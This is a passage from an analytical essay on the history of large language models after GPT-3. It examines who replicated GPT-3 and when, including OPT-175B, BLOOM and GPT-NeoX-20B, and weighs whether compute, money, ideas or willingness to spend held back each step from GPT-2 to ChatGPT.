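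Training was also unstable. Several times the loss shot up, and the engineers went back to an earlier saved copy of the model and lowered the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the parameters. They also tried a simpler method of updating the parameters, but progress soon stalled and they switched back. *Infrastructure and platforms for training*, a set of course notes based on the logbook, adds that a bug in the code for splitting layers across GPUs had already spoiled some early experiments, and that the team abandoned one full-scale attempt and started another.

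All this roughly doubled the length of the run. At the best speed the team reported, Meta's total of 4.30 × 10²³ FLOP would have taken 33 days, but the run took 63. (Susan Zhang, one of the run's leaders, gives 56.) Lockwood concludes that the cluster was productive for 52–59% of the time. At the logbook's rate of $2,500 an hour, 63 days cost about $3.8 million, nearly twice the cost of 33 days.

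The team was small, with 11 core members by Cottier's count, compared with 25 for GPT-3. It had about 1,000 GPUs for three months, too little to test many settings, so it mostly used settings that other laboratories had published.

Meta's money and chips let it build a model of GPT-3's size, OPT-175B, within two years, but the model probably did not match GPT-3's quality. Zhang and colleagues tested it on 16 standard tasks and found that it roughly matched GPT-3 on ten and fell short on three. They also found that it often repeated itself and tended to answer an instruction by writing a conversation that began with that instruction. After the release, people who used both models complained that OPT-175B was much worse in practice. Cottier, who had classed it as a successful replication, later wrote that he probably would not do so again.

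Meta AI announced OPT-175B in *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* on 3 May 2022, 23 months after the GPT-3 paper. Researchers could apply for a copy of the model under a non-commercial licence.

### BLOOM and the French state

BLOOM had 176 billion parameters, one billion more than GPT-3, and public money funded its computing. Le Scao, Fan and colleagues (2022) write in *BLOOM* that the project began when GENCI, a French agency that funds scientific computing, awarded it time on Jean Zay, a public supercomputer. Cottier valued the grant at about $3.4 million. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, started the project with French researchers in natural language processing, and more than 1,200 people from 38 countries eventually registered to take part.

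The run used 384 A100s and took about three and a half months. This is consistent with the 101 days that 384 A100s would need to do GPT-3's training at 30% of their peak speed. The machine was fairly reliable, with one or two GPU failures a week. Adjusted for cluster size, Meta replaced hardware at least twice as often, although the two groups counted failures differently.

Hundreds of people contributed to BLOOM, but very few ran the training. Stas Bekman, the lead engineer at Hugging Face, told Cottier that the engineering group had "probably three" core members. Most of the others worked on areas such as evaluation, ethics, and the training text, which covered 46 human languages and 13 programming languages.

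BLOOM finished training in July 2022, 26 months after the GPT-3 paper, and Cottier judged it similar to GPT-3. Much of the delay came before training began, while the group won a grant, recruited volunteers and assembled the text. A few million dollars and a few hundred A100s were enough to train a model of this size, but the French state did not offer them until GPT-3 had shown what such resources could produce.

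### EleutherAI's borrowed chips

EleutherAI, a group of volunteers, formed in 2020 to make an open copy of GPT-3. It had almost no funding. Google lent it TPUs, which it used to train models of up to 6 billion parameters. The cloud company CoreWeave later lent it 96 A100s, which it used to train GPT-NeoX-20B, a model with 20 billion parameters. Training finished on 25 January 2022, 20 months after the GPT-3 paper. According to Sid Black, who did most of the work, the group spent essentially no money of its own.

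Cottier put the model's training compute at 9.3 × 10²² FLOP, about 30% of GPT-3's. The group reported an average speed of 117 trillion operations a second per GPU, at which the training would have taken the 96 chips about three months. A model of GPT-3's size would have fitted in their memory, but training it at the same speed would have taken nearly 11 months.

EleutherAI's engineers achieved 37.5% of their chips' peak speed, almost twice the utilisation of OpenAI's GPT-3 run, although on newer chips and with a much smaller model. Black told Cottier that a lack of computing power had held the group back more than a lack of talent. Cottier thought it 65% likely that EleutherAI could have replicated GPT-3 by February 2022 with enough chips.

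However, DeepMind's revised scaling laws, published two months after the run ended, implied that a smaller model trained on more text could have reached GPT-3's loss with only 13% more compute than EleutherAI had used. The group therefore had nearly enough compute to train a rough equivalent of GPT-3, but did not yet know the best way to use it. It would also have needed about 1.2 trillion tokens of text, four times as many as GPT-3 processed, which would have been a serious obstacle in itself.

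### Companies with their own hardware

Microsoft and Nvidia were not short of money or hardware. Together they trained Megatron-Turing NLG, with 530 billion parameters, on A100s. Cottier estimated that they finished in about July 2021, 14 months after the GPT-3 paper, and judged the model better than GPT-3. Microsoft was already interested in large language models, having trained the largest publicly known one before GPT-3, but Cottier doubted that the companies would have trained one this large if GPT-3 had been a disappointment. Neither company lacked chips in 2020, so the likeliest reason they did not do it sooner is that they had seen no need to.

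PanGu-α, a Chinese model with 207 billion parameters, shows how far a group could get without Nvidia or Google. Huawei built it with the start-up Recurrent AI, Peking University and the state-sponsored Peng Cheng Laboratory, and trained it on Huawei's own Ascend chips. Cottier dated the training to about October 2020, only five months after the GPT-3 paper. But the developers trained the model on roughly 40 billion tokens, against GPT-3's 300 billion, so it took only a sixth of the compute:

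6 × 207 billion parameters × 40 billion tokens ≈ 5 × 10²² FLOP

Cottier was 90% confident that it was clearly weaker than GPT-3. Huawei's chips could hold and train a model of GPT-3's size, the part that depended most on memory and interconnect. The result does not show whether they could have sustained a run six times as long.

### Cottier's survey

These are the best-documented cases. To find the rest, Cottier looked for every text-prediction model public by 1 September 2022 that took at least 10²³ FLOP to train, used all its parameters for each token, and had a reasonable amount of training text for its size. He found 13. He also examined PanGu-α and GPT-NeoX-20B, which fall below the FLOP threshold by his estimates.

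The table covers the models developed outside OpenAI, Google and DeepMind. Most dates are Cottier's estimates of when training ended, often months before the developers announced the model.

| Model | Parameters | Main developers or sponsors | Training ended | Months after GPT-3 paper | Compared with GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PanGu-α | 207 billion | Huawei and Chinese partners | October 2020 | 5 | weaker |
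| HyperClova | 204 billion | Naver, a South Korean internet company | May 2021 | 12 | perhaps similar, in Korean |
| Jurassic-1-Jumbo | 178 billion | AI21 Labs | June 2021 | 13 | similar |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | Microsoft and Nvidia | July 2021 | 14 | better |
| Yuan 1.0 | 245 billion | Inspur, a Chinese technology company | July 2021 | 14 | probably similar, in Chinese |
| ERNIE 3.0 Titan | 260 billion | Baidu, with Peng Cheng Laboratory | September 2021 | 16 | probably similar, in Chinese |
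| GPT-NeoX-20B | 20 billion | EleutherAI, with CoreWeave's chips | January 2022 | 20 | weaker |
| OPT-175B | 175 billion | Meta | January 2022 | 20 | similar on tests, worse in use |
| BLOOM | 176 billion | Hugging Face and the French state | July 2022 | 26 | similar |
| GLM-130B | 130 billion | Tsinghua University, with Zhipu.AI's chips | by August 2022 | 27 | probably better |

Cottier was 85% confident that every publicly known model of this kind came from a company with more than $10 million in capital that did machine-learning research, or from a partnership that included one. No university, volunteer group or state laboratory had built one alone. Even GLM-130B, which a university team designed, depended on the start-up Zhipu.AI for 96 servers with eight A100s each.

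Cottier concluded from this that access to compute was the largest obstacle to copying GPT-3. He reasoned that people clearly wanted such models, since some had spent millions of dollars on them, yet it took about two years for anyone to share a comparable one with outside researchers. The cost of computing was the most obvious explanation for the delay.

EleutherAI fits this explanation well, since it wanted to copy GPT-3 and had capable engineers but ran out of chips. It is also the only group in the survey that openly tried to match GPT-3 and fell short. The other models come from groups that succeeded, so they cannot show what stopped everyone else. Cottier himself guessed that thousands of companies, and most governments, could have afforded the computing. If so, its price cannot explain why only about a dozen groups trained such a model, and the rest must have lacked something else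 or not wanted to try.

### Shared software

Free software made training large models much easier after 2020. Megatron-LM, which Nvidia published in 2019, splits the work within each layer across GPUs. In April 2021, Nvidia researchers described how to combine this with the other two ways of dividing a large run. Cottier found that the teams behind GPT-NeoX-20B, OPT-175B, Jurassic-1-Jumbo and BLOOM all relied on Megatron-LM and on DeepSpeed, a similar package from Microsoft. Meta's engineers switched to a newer version of Megatron-LM partway through training OPT-175B, which made the run faster and more stable. Meta AI reported a speed per chip about 17% higher than Nvidia's researchers had published for similar hardware.

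Four of the models in the table finished between May and July 2021. New chips explain this timing better than Nvidia's April paper does, because runs of this size take months to prepare and carry out. Amazon began renting out A100s in November 2020, and Naver installed a new supercomputer in October 2020, seven months before it announced HyperClova. The software probably mattered more for the later and poorer groups, since EleutherAI and BLOOM's handful of engineers could hardly have written all of it themselves.

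### Scarce engineers

Few people had trained a model with billions of parameters, and Cottier used his cost model to estimate how much money their experience could save on computing. He estimated that a leading laboratory could have produced an equivalent of GPT-3 by May 2022 with about $2 million of computing in total, while four people with two years of relevant experience between them would have needed about $10 million. He was 70% confident that these figures were roughly right.

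The teams that succeeded had few such people, but they did not need many. Zhang and colleagues credit five people with OPT-175B's training infrastructure and early experiments, BLOOM had about three engineers, and two people did most of the work on GPT-NeoX-20B. At least some of the expertise came from OpenAI. Susan Zhang had worked there on scaling up reinforcement learning, the method behind its game-playing programs, according to *MLSys Seminar Episodes 76 + 77* (Fu, 2023), which announced her talk on OPT-175B.

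EleutherAI's members mostly taught themselves. Before the 20-billion-parameter model, they had trained several with 1 to 4 billion parameters and one with 6 billion. Stella Biderman, the second-largest contributor, told Cottier that they also talked a lot with researchers at DeepMind, OpenAI and elsewhere. They used only about a third of their computing for preparation, and Biderman thought they had "probably got a bit lucky". A volunteer group could therefore acquire most of the skills in about a year and a half, which suggests that the need for talent delayed newcomers but did not shut them out.

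AI21 Labs had raised $34.5 million when it announced Jurassic-1-Jumbo, so a training run of a few million dollars was a large risk for it. Former OpenAI employees, including several of the researchers behind GPT-3, founded Anthropic in 2021. It raised hundreds of millions of dollars within about a year, before it had a product to sell. Such a company needs much of its money for computing. Anthropic's founders could not bring OpenAI's chips with them, but investors were willing to pay a great deal for their experience in using those chips.

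### Groups that had the money and did not try

The view that computing was the main obstacle is hardest to defend for the richest companies. HyperClova was a small investment for Naver, which had about $13 billion in assets, but Naver did not announce the model until a year after the GPT-3 paper. Meta was far richer, but its training run began 17 months after the paper. By then it had trained ordinary language models of up to 13 billion parameters and sparse ones of up to 1.1 trillion. In 2020 it could have rented or bought enough V100s to train a copy of GPT-3.

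Similarly, Amazon was renting out A100 clusters large enough for such a run by the end of 2020, but the main language model it published in this period, released in 2022, had 20 billion parameters.

Google had the chips before OpenAI did. Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer who worked on language models there, told Cottier that the company "clearly had the resources" but that it was unclear whether such a model would have been a priority. Cottier therefore attributed Google's delay mainly to a belief that making language models larger was not very interesting. He ranked OpenAI first, DeepMind second and Google third in attention to scaling, and they reached GPT-3's level in that order.

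His conclusion about compute therefore holds better for some groups than for others. EleutherAI and most universities could not get enough chips, and BLOOM's organisers needed a government to supply them. Google, Meta and Amazon could have started a run like GPT-3's whenever they chose, but until the summer of 2020 they had no reason to think it worth doing. The GPT-3 paper gave them a reason without their having to run the experiment themselves, whereas OpenAI had to commit thousands of GPUs before anyone could be sure of the result.

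## Money, hardware or ideas: which came last at each step

What held a laboratory back differed from group to group, and for OpenAI it may also have differed from step to step.

The binding constraint at each step is whichever of four conditions was met last: the hardware was available to buy or rent, some group could pay for the run, the idea had enough evidence to act on, and someone had chosen to spend the money.

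The decision to spend almost always comes last, because nobody can start a run without the chips, the money and the idea. Asking which requirement came last is therefore useful only with an allowance for the time the work takes. DeepMind, which already had the chips, took about seven months to respond to GPT-3 with Gopher. If a step came within seven or eight months of the date when the last of the chips, money and idea became available, people were probably working during the gap, and that last requirement had held the step back. If the gap was much longer, the missing requirement was willingness to spend.

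The hardware and money columns give the date for any group, unless they name one.

| Step | Hardware on sale | Some group could pay | Idea, with evidence | Someone chose to spend | Came last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, February 2019 | 2017 | 2016 | June 2018 | by early 2019 | the idea |
| GPT-3, May 2020 | 2018 or 2019 | 2017 (Google), 2018 (OpenAI, for one run) | February 2019, stronger in January 2020 | July 2019 | willingness to spend |
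| InstructGPT, trial in January 2021 | 2017 | 2016 | May to September 2020 | by late 2020 | the idea |
| ChatGPT, release in November 2022 | January 2020 | July 2019 | January 2021 to early 2022 | 2022 | willingness to release it |
| ChatGPT, serving everyone who wanted it | after January 2023 | January 2023 | November 2022 | January 2023 | hardware |

### GPT-2

GPT-2 was cheap to train. Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, wrote in a note reproduced on Simon Willison's Weblog (2026) that OpenAI trained it on 32 TPU v3 chips in seven days. At $8 an hour each, that cost about $43,000, almost the same as the estimate from Li's GPU price. Karpathy probably meant boards of four chips, which Google rented out at that price. At the speed Google reached with Meena, 32 boards would have done about 38 petaflop/s-days of work in a week, which fits OpenAI's figure of "tens", while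 32 single chips would have done only about 9.

Either way, the run cost about 0.1% of what OpenAI spent on cloud computing in 2018. Chips were not scarce at this scale either. *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* describes how a researcher linked to the Max Planck Institute of Psychiatry replicated the model on TPUs that Google lent for free. When the researcher mentioned running short, Google's staff usually provided more.

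The idea came last for GPT-2. The transformer dates from June 2017 but was designed for translation. In June 2018 OpenAI's first GPT model showed that a transformer trained on raw text could then learn many language tasks with little extra training. The encyclopedia article *GPT-2* describes GPT-2 as a direct scale-up of that model, with ten times the parameters and ten times the text. GPT-2 came eight months after the first model, so OpenAI can hardly have waited long for money or hardware.

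### GPT-3

GPT-3 is the hardest case, and the verdict depends on whose dates go into the table.

Google and DeepMind fairly clearly had the chips, the money and the published idea for well over a year before they acted. Google had suitable TPU pods by mid-2019 at the latest, and money had never been the problem. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, points out in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) that GPT-3 took only about twice as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind had trained in 2017. GPT-2 had been public knowledge since February 2019, but neither Google nor DeepMind trained a comparable model until the end of 2020.

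The GPT-3 paper came out fifteen months after GPT-2. Microsoft invested five months into that period, the new machine was ready six months later, and the paper followed four months after that. OpenAI kept working throughout, but it lacked a machine with thousands of well-connected GPUs, and it got one only after Microsoft changed its mind. Nvidia had the chips to sell throughout 2019, and the machine was delayed because nobody had ordered it, so the table counts the delay as a lack of willingness, mostly Microsoft's. If the hardware date instead meant when OpenAI could use a suitable machine, it would move to January 2020 and hardware would have come last.

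The date of the idea is also open to dispute. Kaplan and colleagues published the scaling laws in January 2020, about the month the machine was finished. If GPT-3 needed that evidence, the idea came last and the training run followed almost immediately. The main objection is that, although the scaling laws helped OpenAI choose the model's size, Microsoft had committed $1 billion six months earlier, based on GPT-2 and Google's results.

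### InstructGPT

Neither money nor hardware came last at this step. Even for the largest version, the extra training took only about 65 petaflop/s-days, against 3,640 for GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that the method had made the model more helpful than a hundredfold increase in size would have. They wrote that, for their customers' tasks, spending more on training existing models this way was more cost-effective at that point than building larger ones.

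Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, expressed this gain as an equivalent increase in compute. GPT-3 models of every size were trained on the same 300 billion tokens, so their compute is proportional to their parameter counts. InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters beat GPT-3 with 175 billion, about 135 times as many, on three comparisons. The extra training was therefore worth more than a 130-fold increase in compute. Writing a better prompt for GPT-3 also improved its results more than a 130-fold scale-up.

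This measures only human judges' preferences. On standard language tests, InstructGPT did little or no better than GPT-3. The method seems to have brought out abilities the model already had, so calling it a replacement for compute would be an overstatement.

The small version allows a rough check on what was missing before 2020. By the usual rule, the 1.3-billion-parameter model took

6 × 1.3 billion × 300 billion ≈ 2.3 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 27 petaflop/s-days

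to train from scratch, about as much as GPT-2. The 6-billion-parameter model that predicted people's rankings took another 125. At $1.50 per V100-hour, the two come to roughly $220,000. A laboratory with the chips and budgets of 2018 could have paid for an assistant that people preferred to GPT-3 before GPT-3 existed.

It would not have had a working version of the method. OpenAI published a version for summarising text in September 2020 and was testing the first InstructGPT models four months later. It would also have had trouble finding the right requests to train on, because OpenAI got most of its examples from people already using GPT-3. So part of the idea could not be developed until the expensive model existed.

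Dating the step to January 2022, when InstructGPT became the default, makes little difference, because OpenAI could easily have paid for the computing at any time that year.

### ChatGPT

Training and serving need separate rows for ChatGPT, because they ran into different limits.

OpenAI had finished the underlying model by early 2022 and had been testing InstructGPT for a year before that. According to GeekWire, Altman described ChatGPT as a "research preview" of existing technology and said that the board had been talking for months about a chat product. Two board members learned of the launch from screenshots on Twitter. OpenAI evidently treated the launch as a small decision and could probably have made it earlier.

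A chatbot built on plain GPT-3 in 2021 might have been too weak to attract anyone. In that case, the idea dates from early 2022 and the gap shrinks to between eight and ten months, some of which OpenAI spent collecting example conversations. The verdict for this row is therefore weaker than it looks in the table. But Google also had a model built for conversation, LaMDA, by September 2021, and did not open it to the public before ChatGPT.

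Branwen expected that sort of caution to last. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022), written half a year before ChatGPT, Branwen predicted that the largest companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to give the public direct access. A later note in the essay calls this the most important wrong prediction, and adds that nobody inside or outside OpenAI had realised how popular a somewhat improved InstructGPT with a convenient web page would be. If that is right, what was missing was evidence of demand, which only a release could produce.

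Within weeks of ChatGPT's release, hardware became the limit. In mid-January 2023 Nadella asked Altman when OpenAI would start charging. Altman replied that the only real reason to hurry was that "we are just so out of capacity". About two weeks later OpenAI had reached its limit of 6 million daily users and had turned away 50 million people who tried to sign up. It launched a $20 monthly subscription on 1 February, about a week after Microsoft's $10 billion investment.

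Altman had put the cost of a chat at a few cents. With one chat per user per day at three cents,

6 million × $0.03 = $180,000 a day

At that rate, every four weeks OpenAI would spend $5 million, a fairly high estimate of the cost of GPT-3's final training run. If the 50 million people had also come back daily, the bill would have been about $1.7 million a day, or $600 million a year. This is an upper figure for one chat per person per day, since most would not have come back daily.

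The server shortage did not delay ChatGPT's release, because OpenAI did not foresee it. If OpenAI had expected 50 million sign-ups in two months, it would have had good reason to wait for more servers.

### The case that compute decides

The best-known argument for compute is by Rich Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning. In *The Bitter Lesson*, published a month after GPT-2, Sutton (2019) drew on 70 years of AI research to argue that general methods that can use more computing overtake hand-built ones, ultimately because the cost of computation keeps falling. He wrote that most researchers work as if the available computing were fixed, in which case the main way to improve a program would be to build in more human knowledge. But vastly more computing becomes available over slightly longer than a typical project.

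GPT-2 and GPT-3 fit this pattern well. OpenAI trained a plain design to predict the next token and made everything larger. The trend before 2019 fits too. OpenAI's May 2018 analysis, *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, found that the compute used in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold since 2012, or about tenfold a year.

But according to the same analysis, cheaper chips do not explain most of the growth. If the cost of computing halved every two years, it would have fallen only about sixfold over those five years. OpenAI attributed most of the growth to researchers who found ways to use more chips in parallel and were willing to pay for them. It also estimated that even the largest runs used hardware that cost less than $10 million to buy, so companies with budgets in the billions could still spend far more.

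After 2018, the compute used in the largest training runs nearly stopped growing. *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening* (Lyzhov, 2021) counted about ten doublings between 2015 and 2018, and less than one in the following three years. Some of its estimates for Google's models are too high, because Lyzhov assumed four cores to a TPU board instead of eight. This error roughly doubles Meena's figure, but the slowdown remains, since GPT-3 used only about twice as much compute as AlphaGo Zero.

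Chips kept improving in those three years, so something else limited the size of the largest runs. To stay on the old trend, a laboratory in early 2021 would have needed a run about 100 times the size of GPT-3, which Lyzhov estimated would cost $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion. At that price, money may have been a limit even for companies that could easily have paid for GPT-3.

Sutton's argument is about which methods work best over decades, and the years from 2019 to 2022 support it. But it is too broad to explain why GPT-3 arrived in 2020 when the hardware would have allowed it in 2019.

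### The case that conviction decides

Branwen argued a few months after GPT-3 that the hardware and money were already available, but that only OpenAI believed in using them this way. The essay quotes Sutskever as saying that the ideas existed but data and compute were missing, and that once those were available, only conviction was still needed.

According to Branwen, Google Brain was too practical to spend heavily on speculation, and it intended its very large sparse models for products such as Google Translate. Branwen thought DeepMind expected to reach general intelligence by working out the brain's functions one module at a time. It would scale up a method that had already solved a hard problem, as it did with AlphaGo Zero, but it did not plan to build a giant text predictor. OpenAI could not match DeepMind's staff or funding, so it had little chance of winning by DeepMind's methods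 and little to lose by betting on scale.

That last point makes conviction seem less a matter of character. A $5 million run was a sensible gamble for a laboratory that would otherwise come second, but for DeepMind it meant taking chips and people away from a plan that seemed to be working.

Andy Jones made the financial case for an AI overhang, a period in which people can already build something powerful but have not realised it, in *Are we in an AI overhang?* (2020). He put the cost of GPT-3 at $5 million for computing and perhaps $10 million for staff. Google, Amazon and Microsoft were each spending about $20 billion a year on research and another $20 billion on buildings and equipment, so each could have paid for GPT-3 with about three hours of that spending.

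Jones then considered what else might hold back a model 100 times larger. The world's books alone held enough text, and running the finished model would be affordable. Chips were more of a worry. GPT-3 had used about 1% of Nvidia's data-centre sales for one quarter, so several companies scaling up a hundredfold at once could use up the supply. Connecting 500,000 GPUs might also be much harder than connecting 500. Jones still expected projects of that size at Google and Facebook within months.

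The much larger runs that Jones expected at Google and Facebook did not happen. PaLM, the largest run that either company published in the next two years, used eight times GPT-3's compute. Jones had shown that the companies could pay for larger runs, but not that they had a reason to.

Branwen's forecast was wrong in the opposite direction. In the essay, Branwen doubted that many organisations would change their approach, and noted on 26 October 2020 that no ordinary model had yet passed 17 billion parameters. DeepMind began training Gopher within about five weeks. In a later comment under Jones's post, Branwen agreed that both DeepMind and Google Brain had moved a long way towards scaling since May 2020.

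The doubters changed their minds fairly quickly once they had seen results. Even at OpenAI, belief seems to have followed evidence. David Luan told Latent Space that the laboratory had conviction early, helped by Sutskever's constant talk of a world covered in data centres, but that "it wasn't until we started seeing results" that the direction became clear. OpenAI stood out because it needed little evidence and was prepared to pay for more.

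### The case that ideas decide

Branwen also suggested that the transformer mostly improved efficiency, and that older designs would probably have worked too with enough compute. A later experiment shows that they could have needed much more of it.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained transformers and LSTMs side by side at a range of sizes. LSTMs, the standard design before 2017, read text one token at a time. They needed about 8 times as much compute as transformers to reach an easy loss target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to runs of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the researchers estimated a gap of 352 times.

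GPT-3 used 24 times more compute than that, and the gap between LSTMs and transformers should widen with scale. Even if an LSTM needed only 352 times as much compute to match GPT-3, it would have cost $700 million to $1.8 billion, based on an estimate of $2–5 million for GPT-3. No board would have approved that in 2019. This is a long extrapolation, though, from an experiment whose largest models had 29 million parameters, and researchers have spent far less effort on getting the best out of large LSTMs.

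DeepMind's revised scaling laws are a cleaner example of an idea that cut the bill. They are usually called the Chinchilla laws, after the model DeepMind trained to test them. One version predicts the loss from the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D:

loss ≈ 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ N^0.34 + 410.5 ÷ D^0.28

The loss formula has three terms: a constant that no amount of training removes, a term that shrinks as the model grows, and a term that shrinks as the model trains on more text. For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, the second term is 0.06 and the third is 0.25, so OpenAI had spent heavily on reducing a term that was already small.

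Cottier's 15-billion-parameter equivalent of GPT-3 comes from this formula. It would train on 1.17 trillion tokens, which makes the terms 0.14 and 0.17 and gives the same predicted loss as GPT-3, about 2.00. The compute is

6 × 15 billion × 1.17 trillion ≈ 1.05 × 10²³ FLOP

or a third of what GPT-3 used. On a $5 million run that saves over $3 million.

Methods kept improving afterwards. Karpathy reported in 2026 that a model slightly better than GPT-2 takes about three hours and $73 to train on eight newer Nvidia GPUs, which is 600 times cheaper than in 2019. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) cites growth in computing speed per dollar of about 1.3 times a year, or about six times over seven years. Better methods, data and software would then account for the remaining factor of a hundred.

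Most of this came too late to explain the dates. The Chinchilla scaling laws appeared in March 2022, when OpenAI had already trained GPT-2, GPT-3 and InstructGPT and had finished or almost finished GPT-3.5. A threefold saving would not have brought GPT-3 forward much either, since OpenAI could have afforded a single run at full price in 2018. Nobody could have built GPT-3 without the transformer, but the transformer had been public for almost three years when the GPT-3 paper appeared, so it doesn't explain why GPT-3 took until 2020.

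### Causes that feed each other

In practice, money, hardware and ideas each helped to produce the others, but in all three positions they are separate supplies, each with its own arrival date.

The table dates hardware by when the chips went on sale, but laboratories also needed ideas for using many chips together. According to OpenAI's 2018 analysis, the largest projects of 2014 to 2016 used 10 to 100 GPUs because adding more brought less and less benefit. From 2016, new methods such as training on much larger batches of examples raised that limit. Before then, a laboratory with enough money could have bought a thousand GPUs but could not have used them well on one model.

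Results also brought in money. GPT-2 helped persuade Microsoft to invest, and Microsoft's money paid for the machine that trained GPT-3. InstructGPT used requests from GPT-3's customers, ChatGPT used InstructGPT's method, and ChatGPT's users gave Microsoft a much stronger reason to invest the next $10 billion. Singling out one link in this chain as the cause is somewhat arbitrary. The test can identify which link came last before each step, but not which one drove the whole chain.

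It is harder to say how far money also produced the ideas. Three studies from 2025 are relevant, and at first they seem to disagree.

Barnett estimated the compute behind the papers that introduced 36 improvements used in two well-documented open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek's DeepSeek-V3. Half of the improvements took no more compute than GPT-2's training run. All the experiments in the original transformer paper together took about half a petaflop/s-day, on eight P100s. This suggests that good ideas take little compute to develop.

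Some of Barnett's cases used little compute in total but needed more hardware than a small group could get. ZeRO, a Microsoft method for spreading a model's memory over many GPUs, needed almost no arithmetic to test because it does not change the model's answers. But it needed hardware with a peak speed of about 50,000 trillion operations a second, or 400 V100s. Leaving out ideas that needed almost no compute, the compute behind new ideas has been growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year, much faster than chips have become cheaper.

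Barnett notes that these figures understate how much computing researchers used, because they leave out failed attempts, later tests at larger scale, earlier work that an idea built on, and everything that companies such as OpenAI and Google kept to themselves. But researchers with less computing would probably have been more careful with it.

Gundlach and colleagues studied where the efficiency gains came from. They started from an earlier estimate that better methods had made language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In their own tests on small models, the improvements totaled less than a 10-fold gain. Adding other people's estimates for the improvements they had not tested still left the total under 100-fold.

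Their explanation is that the largest improvements grow with scale. They could account for a gain of about 3,360 times at 2023 compute levels, including a factor of 352 from replacing LSTMs with transformers and a factor of 3.7 from the Chinchilla laws. Together, these two make up 88% of that gain in orders of magnitude. The remaining gap to 22,000 is a factor of about 6.5, which might come from better data, which they did not test, or from errors in the extrapolation.

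Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, similarly divided improvements into those that depend on compute and those that don't. They trained small models at two sizes with various improvements switched on and off. Some helped at both sizes, by up to 3.5 times in combination. Others made the small models worse and only caught up with the baseline as the models grew. The researchers classed the transformer as dependent on compute, but estimated from the original translation results that it was already 20 to 50 times as efficient as its rivals in 2017.

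These findings are compatible because Barnett counted all improvements equally, while Gundlach and colleagues found that very few of them matter much. The transformer was cheap enough for a small group to invent, but such a group could not have learned how much more valuable it would become at a scale its inventors did not try.

The evidence that larger models would keep improving came from training larger models, in GPT-2, the scaling-law experiments and then GPT-3 itself. Gundlach and colleagues add that an improvement that looks modest in small tests is hard to recognise before someone pays for a large test. Google's researchers drew a reasonable inference from their fixed-size experiments, but they lacked results that only a larger budget would have given them. Laboratories that could not afford all the evidence they wanted had to rely on conviction.

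The size of that gap is uncertain from these studies. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated across several orders of magnitude, and the original scaling laws turned out to be partly wrong. DeepMind found the correction by training over 400 models, so that idea itself took a lot of computing.

### How far to trust the dates

Several of the table's dates are uncertain. OpenAI has not said when it decided to train GPT-3 or when training began, and it has not published GPT-3.5's size or compute. The hardware date for GPT-3 is a two-year range. The verdicts for GPT-2 and InstructGPT are still sound, because both runs needed so little money and hardware that the dates for either would have to be wrong by years to change the verdict. The GPT-3 verdict would change with a different definition of either available hardware or sufficient evidence, and the ChatGPT verdict depends on whether people would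 have wanted a chatbot built on plain GPT-3.

The last requirement to arrive may have delayed a step only briefly, if another had arrived shortly before it. If someone had offered OpenAI a large machine in 2018, GPT-3 would still have needed GPT-2's results, from February 2019. Adding the seven months that DeepMind took gives about September 2019, some eight months before GPT-3's actual release. For GPT-2, the second-to-last requirement was the transformer. If someone had immediately thought of training one on raw text, adding the same seven months gives early 2018, about a year before GPT-2 appeared.

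ChatGPT has the widest range of possible delays. If the trial version of InstructGPT was good enough, OpenAI could have released a chatbot in early 2021, more than a year and a half before it did. If the chatbot needed GPT-3.5, the delay was at most a few months.

The table also has only four cases, and they are not independent, since each model after GPT-2 built on the one before. All four come from the same laboratory and were included because they worked, so the table leaves out any laboratory that had the conviction, spent the money and got nothing useful. Megatron-Turing NLG is close to such a case. Microsoft and Nvidia used more compute on it than OpenAI had on GPT-3, but very few people outside the field have heard of it.
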